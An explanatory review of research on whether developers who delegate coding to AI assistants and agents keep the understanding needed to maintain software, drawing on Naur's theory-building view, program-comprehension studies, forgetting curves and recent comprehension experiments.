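# Can developers who rely on AI coding assistants keep the understanding needed to maintain software?

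## What must people understand to maintain a program?

Software maintenance is all the work people do on a program after its first release. They repair faults, adapt the program to new machines and laws, and add functions that users ask for. This work can go on for decades, often long after the original developers have left. Maintainers need to know how the program works, why its developers built it that way and what a given change will break. Developers have mostly gained that knowledge by writing, reading and changing the code. AI coding assistants, which use language models to complete, suggest, explain or edit code, now do much of that work. Researchers and developers disagree about whether people will keep the knowledge and whether they will still need it.

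Studies and surveys have found that more than 80 percent of maintenance work goes into enhancing and adapting software rather than repairing it, according to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering. For example, a shop may want a new way to pay, or a phone app may need to run on the next operating system. Before making such a change, maintainers work out which parts of the system it will touch, what it will cost and what could go wrong, which the guide calls impact analysis. They need detailed knowledge of the software's structure to do this. Good code makes the job easier, and engineers use the word maintainability for how easily code can be changed correctly. Maintainability is a property of the codebase, meaning all the source code of one system, so it can be high even when nobody on the staff knows the system.

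The guide also lists eight "laws" of software evolution that Meir Lehman and others developed over about twenty years of research. One of them, conservation of familiarity, is directly relevant to AI assistants. It holds that developers, sales staff and users must all keep their mastery of a system as it changes, and that they lose some of it when the system grows too fast.

### How much time understanding takes

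The most detailed measurement predates AI coding assistants. In 2016, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded the keyboard and mouse activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies, covering seven projects and 3,148 working hours (*Measuring program comprehension*, 2018). On average, the developers spent 57.62 percent of their time on comprehension, 23.96 percent on navigation (searching, clicking and scrolling to the right place) and 5.02 percent on editing code.

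The 58 percent figure defines comprehension broadly. Nearly half of it was time spent reading in a web browser, including documentation, forum answers and email, and only about 20 percentage points were spent in the programming environment itself. The researchers could not record understanding directly, so they inferred it from traces such as mouse movement over a page. Earlier estimates ranged from 35 percent, in an experiment with ten participants, to 70 percent, in a study of 18 people, most of them not professionals. "Roughly half or more" is a fair summary for that period, but these studies don't measure the share for developers who use AI assistants today.

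Xia and colleagues found that developers with less than three years' experience spent 66 percent of their time on comprehension, against 44 percent for those with more than five. They also report more comprehension in maintenance projects than in new development, 63.22 against 53.54 percent. They give the same two figures for Java and C# projects, although that comparison groups the projects differently, so one pair is almost certainly a mistake. Maintenance still seems to involve more comprehension, because their figures for each project average about 61 percent for the three maintenance projects and 55 percent for the four in development.

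Developers, then, spent very little of their day typing code. An assistant that saved only the typing would save little time, so its larger effect must come from how it changes the reading and thinking. Missing or inadequate comments and documents may help explain why the reading takes so long. In the same study, researchers replayed 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. In 92 of them the code had too few comments or none, and in 79 the documents were missing, incomplete or ambiguous.

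### A small example

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a program works, used to predict what a change will do. For example, a hypothetical billing program adds a 2 percent fee to every invoice more than 30 days late, unless the customer number begins with 7. The exception exists because the company once bought a competitor, gave the competitor's customers numbers beginning with 7, and took over contracts that forbid late fees. Nobody recorded this in the code, so the exception looks like a leftover from an old test.

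Suppose a program uses customer numbers to decide who is exempt from a fee, and the sales department wants to renumber all customers. A developer who has only the code can see what the rule does but not why it exists. She renumbers the customers, the tests pass, and she releases the change. The next month, several hundred customers are charged fees that their contracts rule out. A colleague who knew that the exemption came from those contracts would have foreseen the problem and tied the exemption to the contract before renumbering. Both developers can read the rule, but the colleague also has system understanding, a mental model of this particular system that includes the reasons for its design.

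### Naur's "theory" of a program

Much of the current debate goes back to *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), which argues that programmers' main product is the knowledge they build up while programming, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory, a term he used in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

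Naur named three ways in which a programmer's theory goes beyond any document. The programmer can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world (the 7 stands for the customers of the purchased company) and can justify why each part is as it is. The programmer can also see how a requested change resembles something the program already does. If the company buys another competitor with unusual contracts, a programmer who has the theory will reuse the existing exemption instead of writing a new one. Naur thought that rules could not capture this sense of likeness, any more than they could capture how people recognize a face or a tune.

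His main case is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second team received the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the original team. It then sent its proposals for the extension to the original team for review. In several major cases, the second team had not used facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation, and had instead added patches that "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". The original team spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With that help, the project succeeded. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without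 access to the original team. After about ten years, the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and give useful results, and the loss becomes apparent only when someone requests a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur held that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible" and that new programmers have to work alongside people who already have it, much as music students learn an instrument from a teacher. If no such people remain, he thought a new team would usually do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

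This evidence is thin. Naur offers two cases, both from his own experience or from people who told him of theirs. In the other case, long-standing programmers of a factory-monitoring system could clear up faults that baffled others who had the full documentation. The compiler case may show only that documents can fail in practice, not that they must, since the original team had written down the facilities that the second team overlooked. Naur's stronger claim, that documents must fail, depends on his argument that no rules can capture likeness, which assumes that readers of the documents need such rules.

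### Three kinds of assistant

Assistants differ in how much of the code they write. As the developer types in the editor, a completion tool suggests the rest of the line or function, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The developer still decides where each piece of code goes and what it is for, and sees the new code a few lines at a time.

A chat assistant responds to requests in ordinary language. It can write a whole function, such as one that calculates late fees, and it can explain an error message or a piece of old code. The developer then copies the generated code into the codebase and adapts it to the existing code. The assistant writes most of the new code, but the developer has to know enough about the existing code to make the two work together.

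A coding agent can write nearly all of the code. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines it as a language model with tools for reading and writing files and running programs, so it can write code, execute it, read the output and revise. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents break a goal into steps and work with compilers, debuggers and version control, which records every change to a codebase. A developer might ask an agent to renumber all customers and get back a finished change to forty files, with the tests already run. In this fullest form of delegation, the developer states the task and then accepts, reviews or rejects the result.

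Many products combine all three, and a developer's habits matter as much as the tool. One developer might accept completions without reading them, while another spends an hour questioning an agent about its change.

### What people can lose

People who worry about "losing understanding" treat three kinds of knowledge as one, though each can be lost separately. One of these, system understanding, is one person's knowledge of one system. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and argue that comprehending a whole system is a different activity from comprehending code. The developer in the billing example, for instance, comprehended the code well.

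Programming skill is the general ability to write, read and debug code. An expert who changes employers keeps this skill but starts with no understanding of the new employer's systems. One senior developer told Xia and colleagues that after more than 20 projects, most of them alike, he could foresee from a requirements document how the code would look. He said an unfamiliar kind of project would still take him a long time. Conversely, someone who has maintained one system for fifteen years may know it thoroughly but grow slow at debugging anything else if an assistant now does the debugging.

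Shared understanding is what a team can draw on together. Storey (2026) points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that no member needs to hold all of it. When the only colleague who remembers the contracts retires, the team loses that knowledge, even though nobody who stays has forgotten anything. The team still has the knowledge if two people know about the contracts and one of them forgets.

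For this reason, a finding about one kind of loss is weak evidence about the others. A quiz on code that participants finished an hour ago measures system understanding on a very small scale, and a programming test without the assistant measures skill. Neither measures what a team knows about its software after three years, when several members have left.

### Two kinds of debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between the understanding that a person or team has and the understanding that their work needs. This follows the working definition in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner articles, company posts and preprints. Usage is not settled. Storey uses the term only for teams, and some authors speak of comprehension debt, often when they mean a single developer. Under the working definition, the debt depends on how much understanding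 the work needs. A developer who runs a script once and deletes it has no cognitive debt, however little she understood it, but the same level of understanding may leave her with considerable debt on a billing system that must run for ten years.

The term "cognitive debt" is modeled on "technical debt", a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in the early 1990s. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code, such as a copied block or a hurried patch, that save time now but make later changes harder. Tools can help estimate it by measuring complexity and counting breaches of good coding practice, as the *SWEBOK Guide* describes. Scanning a codebase cannot directly detect cognitive debt, because that debt is in people's minds.

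Technical debt and cognitive debt can each exist without the other. An agent may produce tidy, well-tested code that no person understands, and a lone programmer may fully understand her own tangled code. Each debt can also worsen the other. The *SWEBOK Guide* lists limited understanding of the software as a cause of technical debt, since people who do not know a system tend to patch it. Storey suspects that AI may be reducing technical debt while making cognitive debt grow faster. If she is right, the usual measures of code quality could improve while a team's understanding of its system declines.

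### Two opposed expectations

If people build their knowledge of a program by working on it, as Naur argued, we can expect developers who give that work to an assistant to know their systems less well and practice their skills less. Their teams would then have less knowledge and skill to rely on, and later changes would probably take longer or break more.

The opposing view is that agents will do the maintenance too, and human understanding will matter less. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, quotes Naur's claim that program text and documentation cannot carry the main design ideas, and replies: "We claim the opposite." Agents retain nothing between sessions, he argues, so the theory of a program has to be stored outside them, and most of it can be stored in the code, where anyone can read, run and check it. In the billing example, a test could check that no customer from the purchased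 company pays a late fee. The test would fail as soon as the renumbering removed the exemption, which would alert even a developer who had never heard of the purchase.

Monperrus concedes that the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed, so they go into comments, which tests do not check. If the old contracts expired, the test would still pass and would protect a rule that no longer had a purpose. His measurements, on 29,260 records of agents at work, cover what agents write and whether what they learned still holds months later. He did not measure how well newcomers extend someone else's design, as they had to in Naur's compiler example. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) answers Naur differently, arguing that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively.

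The two camps disagree about what a maintainer can recover from files alone. Someone can accept that delegation weakens developers' understanding and still deny that the software will suffer. An agent starting a new session is like Naur's second team, except that it has only the program text, the documents and the tests, and can't consult the original team. If agents regularly find the extension that fits the existing design, developers can understand less without harming the software. If agents patch as the second team did, somebody has to know the system well enough to notice. In Naur's case, the patched compiler was still in service ten years later.

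## How do writing, reading and changing code build understanding, and what does delegation remove?

How much a maintainer can recover from a program's files depends on how people come to understand code. Since the 1970s, researchers have given programmers unfamiliar programs and recorded what they look at, what they say and what they remember afterwards. Most of these experiments are small and use short programs, but together they show fairly clearly how programmers form a mental model of the code.

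### Guessing first or tracing first

A reader who works top-down guesses what a program is for and then checks the guess against the code. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes Ruven Brooks's version of this process. The reader makes a first guess, such as "this program produces invoices," as soon as she knows anything about the program, often just its name. From that she derives narrower guesses, for instance that the program must look up customers, add up amounts and charge for late payment. Once a guess is specific enough to check, she scans the code for what Brooks called beacons, visible details that usually signal a particular operation. For example, a pair of loops that compares two values and swaps them is a beacon for sorting. When she finds the beacon, she ties those lines to her guess and moves on to the next guess. If no guess explains some of the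 lines, she has to revise her guesses.

Reading this way is fast because most lines never get a close reading, and experience helps. Tiemens describes an experiment by Susan Wiedenbeck in which experts who had briefly studied a program recalled 77 percent of its beacon lines and 47 percent of the others, while novices recalled more of the other lines than of the beacons. This kind of reading can also mislead, because readers can rarely think of many alternative guesses and so tend to reinterpret the code to fit the one they have. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a review of comprehension experiments reports that Wiedenbeck later planted false beacons in programs, and that these tended to give programmers the wrong idea of what the code did.

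In bottom-up comprehension, the reader starts by working out what each statement does to the data, then groups statements into larger units until she can say what the whole does. For example, one line might set a total to zero, and a loop might then read numbers and add each to the total. Within a few seconds, an experienced reader sees these lines as a single unit that adds up the numbers. The same appendix lists several memory experiments in which experienced programmers stored groups of statements as single units and remembered their meaning more than their wording.

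Programmers tend to work top-down where they know the subject and bottom-up where they don't, according to the earlier research that Corritore and Wiedenbeck summarize in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*. A developer who knows invoicing can guess what most of a billing program does. When she reaches an exemption for customer numbers that begin with 7, her knowledge of invoicing doesn't explain it, so she has to switch to tracing the code.

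### How much of the program to read

For *Mental models and software maintenance*, Littman, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers as they extended a personnel database. Some used what the researchers called a systematic strategy, tracing the flow of data through the program to learn how it behaved as a whole. Others used an as-needed strategy and studied only the parts they expected to change. The systematic readers changed the program successfully, but the as-needed readers did not.

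The researchers explained the result by the kind of knowledge each group gathered. As-needed readers had static knowledge, meaning they knew what the parts of the program were and what each did. Systematic readers also had causal knowledge of how the parts affect one another, so they could see when a change in one place would disrupt another.

Letovsky and Soloway (1986), two members of the same team, show how such a mistake happens in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*. They asked six professionals to add a "restore" command to a personnel database program of about 300 lines, so that users could bring back a record they had just deleted. One of them used the existing delete routine as a template. That routine added one to a counter, which the documentation described as the number of changes made during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied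 the line. But the program used the counter only to decide, at the end of a session, whether it needed to save the database again. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his new routine should have subtracted one. The line that showed this was in the main routine, which he wasn't looking at. His version saved the database more often than necessary, which was harmless here, but he made the mistake despite understanding every line in front of him.

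The split between the two strategies has been less clear in larger programs. The database in the 1987 study had only 200 lines, and reading every line is impractical in a program of a million. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave twelve experienced programmers a text formatter of 636 lines, and none of them read it systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures and less than a third of its lines. They generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. The systematic readers in the 1987 study also chose that strategy themselves, so they may have succeeded because they were better or more patient programmers.

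Still, thorough reading tends to produce better results when researchers compare people on the same task. Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, expected the systematic strategy to fail on a library system of 3,600 lines, but found that students who used it were more likely to make correct changes. In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy (2004) asked five developers to change the automatic saving of files in a text editor of about 65,000 lines, too many to read in full. The successful developers read enough to grasp the main structures, followed references from one piece of code to the next, and wrote a detailed plan before changing anything. The unsuccessful ones skimmed and guessed, and sometimes looked at relevant code without noticing it. The careful approach didn't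 take longer, and its users finished the change in close to half the time allowed. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests a way to reconcile the earlier ones, which is that a maintainer can leave most of a large program unread as long as she follows the connections into and out of the code she is changing.

Developers' understanding of a program accumulates over several changes. Corritore and Wiedenbeck observed 30 professional programmers who first studied a program of about 800 lines and later modified it twice. The programmers opened fewer than half of the files during each modification, yet by the end they had built a broad view of the program. Each change gives a developer a reason to look at some part of the code, and after enough changes she has looked at nearly all of it.

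### What writing and debugging add

All of these studies are about people reading code that someone else wrote. The claim that writing code builds understanding rests more on argument than on measurement. A programmer writing code has to choose a name for each value, a place to keep it and something to do when it is missing, and she usually considers at least one alternative. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) base their experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* on the reasoning that people who wrote a piece of code can compare it with what they remember writing and why, while people who have never seen it can only trace it and judge it against the task description. Those who had a chat assistant write it probably fall somewhere in between.

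Running code gives a developer feedback that reading and writing it do not, because the program may fail in a way she did not expect. An error message or a wrong result shows her that her mental model is mistaken, and often roughly where. Koenemann and Robertson believed that most of the interactions their programmers missed would have become obvious at once if the programmers had been able to test their changes.

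She then has to find the cause. Starr and Storey's *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) describes this as building a mental model of what caused the unexpected behavior. Confusion prompts three kinds of mental work that inform one another. The developer uses intuition from past problems to decide where to look, tries to get the situation clear in her mind, and experiments on the program to see what happens, which the theory calls "poking and seeing". The process ends when she figures out the cause and has an updated mental model.

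Suppose an invoice total is one cent too low. The developer suspects rounding because she has run into rounding errors before. She enters three charges of 1.004 dollars and gets 3.00, although they add up to 3.012, which should round to 3.01. So the program must be rounding each charge before adding. Knowing this order, she can predict which other totals will be off. This is the kind of causal knowledge the as-needed readers lacked, and she gained it without setting out to study the program.

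The theory also acknowledges that troubleshooting is tiring. Drawing on it, Tavantzis and colleagues warn that troubleshooting may take developers more effort when AI wrote the code, which would make it harder to maintain their understanding over a system's lifetime. An agent that runs the tests and fixes its own mistakes spares developers much of that effort, but they also miss whatever they would have learned from it.

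### How quickly developers forget code

People lose this knowledge as well as gain it. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues surveyed open-source developers about files they had worked on and used 60 of the replies. Without looking, each developer rated how well they knew one file, from 1 (barely its purpose) to 9 (its purpose, use and structure). The researchers took the dates of the developer's edits from the project's records and compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

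R = e^(−t/s)

Here R is the share of the original knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the person last worked on the material, and e is about 2.718. The knowledge fades more slowly when the memory strength s is higher, and about 37 percent is left after s days. If a developer last edited a file 45 days ago and rates her familiarity at 5, which the researchers treated as 50 percent, her memory strength is 45 divided by 0.693, or about 65.

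That is the median for the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day. With s = 65, a developer who writes a file and never returns to it would keep about 63 percent of her knowledge of it after 30 days, 50 percent after 45 days, 25 percent after 90 days and 6 percent after half a year. The developers themselves estimated slightly faster forgetting, with a median of 30 days to forget half of a file.

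Developers who had edited a file repeatedly knew it much better. The number of days on which they had edited it correlated with familiarity at 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The share of the file's lines that were their own correlated with familiarity at 0.55. One participant had edited a file on 11 different days, the last of them 299 days before the survey, and still rated their familiarity at 8. The simple curve would have predicted about 1 percent for that person. Krüger and colleagues conclude that the curve applies only when no other factors, mainly repeated edits, affect familiarity.

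Many participants said they followed other people's changes to their files, but how closely they did so had almost no correlation with how well they knew the file (0.04). This surprised the researchers, who wondered whether some participants had only read the notifications. A developer who approves an agent's changes is also following someone else's edits to her file. The change she reviews shows which lines were added and removed, but usually not the alternatives its author rejected or the attempts that failed, so even an attentive reviewer gets only a partial view.

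These figures come from people's own ratings of how well they knew a file, which were not tested for accuracy. In interviews for a later study, *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig found that developers lowered their ratings of their own knowledge as they reflected on their systems. The developers considered the architecture and the intent of the code most important to remember, and what they thought important was related to what they recalled correctly. Developers may therefore remember the reasons behind a design longer than its details, which a single curve for "familiarity" would not show.

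The survey took place before AI coding assistants existed, so its participants were forgetting code that people had written. Anyone who compares developers who delegate with a developer who remembers everything will overstate the effect of delegation. The project records could also mislead a researcher who repeated the survey now, because they often list an agent's change under the name of the developer who accepted it, even though she may never have opened the file.

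### Handing part of the thinking to a tool

Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that it demands less mental effort. For example, someone who writes an appointment in a calendar no longer has to keep it in mind. Developers have always done this by calling libraries whose code they have never read and pasting in snippets they only half understand. Tavantzis and colleagues argue that AI has changed the scale and speed of the practice.

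Offloading often involves a trade-off. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and others, each with 172 participants. People who offloaded more did better on the immediate task but worse on an unexpected memory test. When the researchers told participants about the test in advance and made them offload anyway, the harm to memory almost disappeared. People had remembered less because they put no effort into remembering something they didn't expect to need, not because the tool prevented them from remembering it.

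A coding agent can make decisions for a developer, whereas a calendar only stores the ones its owner has made. A developer who delegates may therefore lack understanding because she never considered the question, rather than because she forgot the answer.

### One change made by hand and through an agent

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to extend a sports web application of about 3,800 lines through ordinary maintenance tasks. One task was to add a distance field to a form, make it respond to the user, and save its value in the browser's storage. The example below is an invented version of that task, in which users can enter a distance in kilometers or miles. The developer makes the change in two imagined scenarios that end with exactly the same code.

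Working by hand, she first finds the form and the three functions behind it: one clears the fields, one fills them with saved values, and one saves what the user typed. She adds the field and decides to store every distance in kilometers, rounded to one decimal place. She enters 5 miles and saves, but when she reopens the form, the field is empty. She finds 8.0 in the browser's storage, so saving works and the fault must be in the function that fills the form. That function lists each field by name, and she had not added the new one. After she adds it, the form shows 4.97 miles, because 5 miles is 8.047 kilometers and her rounding dropped the 0.047. She changes the code to store the full value and round only what appears on the screen. Finally, she remembers that existing users have no saved distance. A zero would lower the average on the team page, so she leaves their field blank.

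If she delegates the task instead, she asks an agent to add a distance field with a choice of units to the profile form and save the value. The agent reads the files, edits the three functions, fixes a failing test and reports that all tests pass. She gets about 80 changed lines and a short summary. She opens the form, enters a distance, sees that it works and accepts the change.

| Question | By hand | Through the agent |
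|---|---|---|
| Where does the field go? | She searches for the form and the code behind it | She names the form in her request |
| Which unit does the program store? | She chooses kilometers | The code contains the choice; she may notice it |
| When does it round? | She gets it wrong, sees 4.97 and corrects it | The code is right from the start |
| Which functions need to know about the field? | She misses one and traces the fault | The agent edits all three |
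| What do existing users see? | She thinks of the team average and chooses a blank | The question never comes up for her |
| Is the change finished? | She tests until she trusts it | She reads the summary, tries it once and accepts |

She made four design choices and found two faults when working by hand, whereas with the agent she decided what to ask for and whether to accept the result. A developer who knows the application well might have specified the unit and how to treat existing users in her request, and would then have made those decisions herself.

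The code is the same whether the developer wrote it or delegated it, so users would notice no difference and measures of maintainability would show none. The difference appears when, for example, a colleague proposes rounding the stored distances to one decimal place to keep the data tidy. A developer who once saw rounding turn 5 miles into 4.97 will probably object. A developer who delegated the work never saw that error and will find the suggestion reasonable. Unless a test covers that case, the change will introduce the error.

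### What this predicts, and what careful reading can make up

If understanding forms this way, delegation should affect some kinds of knowledge more than others. A developer who delegated the distance field can still say what it does and find it quickly. She would probably have more trouble predicting what a change to it would break, which takes causal knowledge, and the most trouble explaining why the code stores unrounded values.

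The loss should also depend on how often a file changes. Suppose the developer who wrote the field starts with full knowledge of it, and the one who skimmed the agent's version starts with half. If both forget at the median rate that Krüger and colleagues found for a single edit, the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25 after 45 days, and to about 3 after six months. If nobody touched the code for a year, it would hardly matter who or what had written it, because any maintainer would have to relearn it (the reasons for the design may be an exception, if people remember those for longer). In a file that changes every few weeks, a developer who delegates every change misses the regular renewal of knowledge that editing by hand would give her. Delegation should therefore reduce understanding most in the parts of a system that change most often, which are also where people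 need it most often.

Developers may be able to build this understanding without typing the code themselves. The systematic readers filmed by Letovsky and colleagues gained causal knowledge of the program by tracing it. A developer can trace an agent's change in the same way. She can follow the distance from the form to the storage and back, predict what will happen to 5 miles, and then run the program to check. The offloading experiments suggest that expecting to need the knowledge later would also help, for instance because she will have to explain the change to a colleague.

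Some evidence for this comes from programming. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, students who understood the code better went from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as those who understood it less. But there were only 15 students, and the inspecting may not have caused the understanding, since people who understand more may also know better what to check.

Careful reading takes time, which limits how far it can replace the work an agent has done. Tavantzis and colleagues note that people build mental models slowly and bit by bit, which may not match the pace of AI-assisted work. A developer who accepts ten changes a day would have to trace all ten, and on some days that could take most of the time the agent had saved her.

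Reading also cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down, but a developer who thinks to question the code can sometimes find the reason by experimenting. For example, to learn why the program stores 5 miles as 8.04672 instead of 8.0, she can take a few minutes to round the value, enter 5 miles and see that the program returns 4.97.

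## Do developers understand code an assistant wrote for them as well as code they wrote?

In four experiments published since late 2025, people programmed with different amounts of AI help and then took a test on the code. In two, the test covered a program the participants had just produced, and they understood it less well when an assistant had written much of it. In the other two, participants changed an existing codebase, and the researchers found no clear difference in understanding. However, those two studies had only 15 and 21 participants and could easily have missed a difference.

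### Finding faults in a program one has just produced

Oertel and colleagues measured understanding by planting faults in code. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each had three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition so that an easy task would not favor one condition.

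Participants thought the study was about code quality and speed, so they had no reason to memorize anything. They did not learn whether they could use the chat until they had read the task and said they were ready to start. Each solution then had to pass a set of tests, so both the handwritten and chat-written programs worked.

Next, the experimenter put four faults into each program the participant had produced, and five into a ready-made program for the task the participant had only read about. A fault might turn a plus into a minus or change a limit by one. Participants searched for the faults without outside help.

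| | Handwritten | Written with the chat | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (modeled) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The statistical model behind the modeled times adjusts for the task, the order of the tasks and the participants' skill. By these figures, people who had used the chat kept about 60 percent of an author's advantage over someone new to the code in faults found, and about 83 percent in time per fault. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program evidently teach people a good deal about that program.

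The difference between handwritten and chat-written code is real but imprecise. Participants needed 21.7 percent less time per fault in their own code, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 38 percent, so the true difference could be trivial or substantial. The difference between chat-written and unseen code is much firmer. (One sentence in the paper compares handwritten and unseen code the wrong way round. Participants took 2.7 times as long per fault in the unseen code.)

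Much of the advantage people had with their own code came from remembering it. When asked afterwards how they had found each fault, participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3 percent of the faults they found in handwritten programs and 34.3 percent of those they found in chat-written ones. Combined with the shares of faults found, this means that people caught roughly half of all the faults in their own code from memory, and about a quarter of those in the chat-written code. They caught the others by thinking, which accounted for at least as large a share of all the faults in the chat-written code as in their own.

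Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as much as comprehension. They argue that a developer needs both, and note that participants who rated their own understanding higher also found faults faster.

Five participants said they knew where to look because they had already made mistakes while writing the program. This fits the idea that debugging builds a mental model, although five people's explanations are weak evidence for it.

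Participants also wrote programs faster with the chat, taking an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand. The ten minutes saved far exceed the half minute lost in the search for faults, but developers return to real code many times, so a single search is weak evidence of whether the chat saves time overall.

The programs were tiny, each a single method, so someone who forgot one could reread it in a minute or two. The assistant was also fairly weak. It ran on Qwen3-32B, which the researchers hosted themselves, with its step-by-step "thinking" turned off. When they tested the model on the grade task beforehand, giving it only the task description, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to step in, and probably learned something from it.

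### When an agent writes nearly everything

With a coding agent, a developer can finish a program without handling the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects understanding in a study of 54 computer science students who built a small web game. The game, "zic-zac-zoe", is a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or a column.

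The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and summarized its changes. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only general snippets of a few lines, so the student had to write the game. The study therefore compares two ways of using AI. The researchers chose not to ban AI for one group because participants in such studies often use ChatGPT anyway.

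Students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, of which they could now see only the snippets in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that occur in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognize one's own code next to an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
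| Give the purpose of a piece of code | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what a change would do | 74% | 75% |

Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67 percent and chatbot users about 84 percent. The researchers report a Cohen's *d* above 0.8. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 71 percent of the time.

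The gap was widest when students had to pick which of two snippets that did the same thing was in their program. Agent users did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. This gap matters least for maintenance, because a maintainer rarely needs to know which of two equivalent snippets her program uses. The questions about purpose were closer to what a maintainer needs to know, and the gap on those was still 23 points.

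There was no gap on questions about predicting the effect of a change. This counts against the view that people learn how the parts of a program affect one another mainly by working on it, since delegation should then harm prediction more than recall. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. The questions also displayed the relevant snippet, so general knowledge may have been enough to answer them. One question was what would happen if an element on the page got a new identifier while the code that looked it up kept the old one. Each student answered at most three questions of this type, which is too few to settle whether delegation harms prediction.

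Agent users also had more code to understand. Their main file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because they had completed more of the game. Students who had completed more of the game did not score noticeably better or worse on the questions, so having an unfinished game does not seem to have made the test easier. But agent users with longer files tended to score lower, so the extra length may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

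### Why agent users could still extend their game

The researchers then gave students 20 minutes to extend the game. The students had to let a player win by taking all four corners, color the two symbols, and add a reset button. Everyone now had only the restricted chatbot. 16 percent of the students said they had expected to extend or modify their code.

The agent users did about 4 percentage points better than the chatbot users, but the confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment doesn't show that either group did better. If understanding were all that mattered, the chatbot users should have done better.

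The reason seems to be that agent users started from a better game. Several points in the extension task depended on parts that the student should already have built. For example, a student got no credit for coloring the symbols if the game had no working way to place them. Balepur and colleagues estimated how much each influence contributed to the agent group's score, in percentage points:

17.7 (better starting code) − 20.4 (lower comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8

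Only the first two figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. Among students who started with equally good code, the first term disappears, and the remaining two leave the agent users about 14 points behind. This is why the researchers report that the result reverses once they control for accuracy on the initial task.

That adjusted comparison is less reliable than the plain one. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, but the quality of the starting code depended on which assistant a student used. A student who got a complete game working with only the restricted chatbot was probably a better programmer than one who did so with an agent. The researchers adjusted for ability using a 12-question quiz on web programming, which can measure only part of that difference. The experiment therefore gives fairly direct evidence that agent users knew less about their code but extended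 it about as well as the others. It is plausible that they would have extended it better had they understood it more, but that claim depends on the adjusted comparison.

Among chatbot users, students who did better on the quiz built more accurate games. Among agent users, nearly all the games were accurate regardless of quiz score, but the stronger students still understood their code better. A teacher or manager who saw only the agent users' games could not have told which students understood their code.

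### Changing a codebase that already exists

Maintainers spend much of their time on code that someone else wrote. Qiao and colleagues studied this with the 15 graduate students who extended the sports application. The study used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that offers completions and chat inside the editor. Each student added one feature without Copilot and then a similar feature with it. They had 30 minutes for each and took a comprehension test after both.

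With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the feature in about 10 and a half minutes instead of 21, and passed 7.2 of 13 automated tests instead of 4.2. Their comprehension scores changed little, from 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot to 7.27 with it. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. With Copilot, one student passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 15 for comprehension, after "copying and pasting the first solution it gave".

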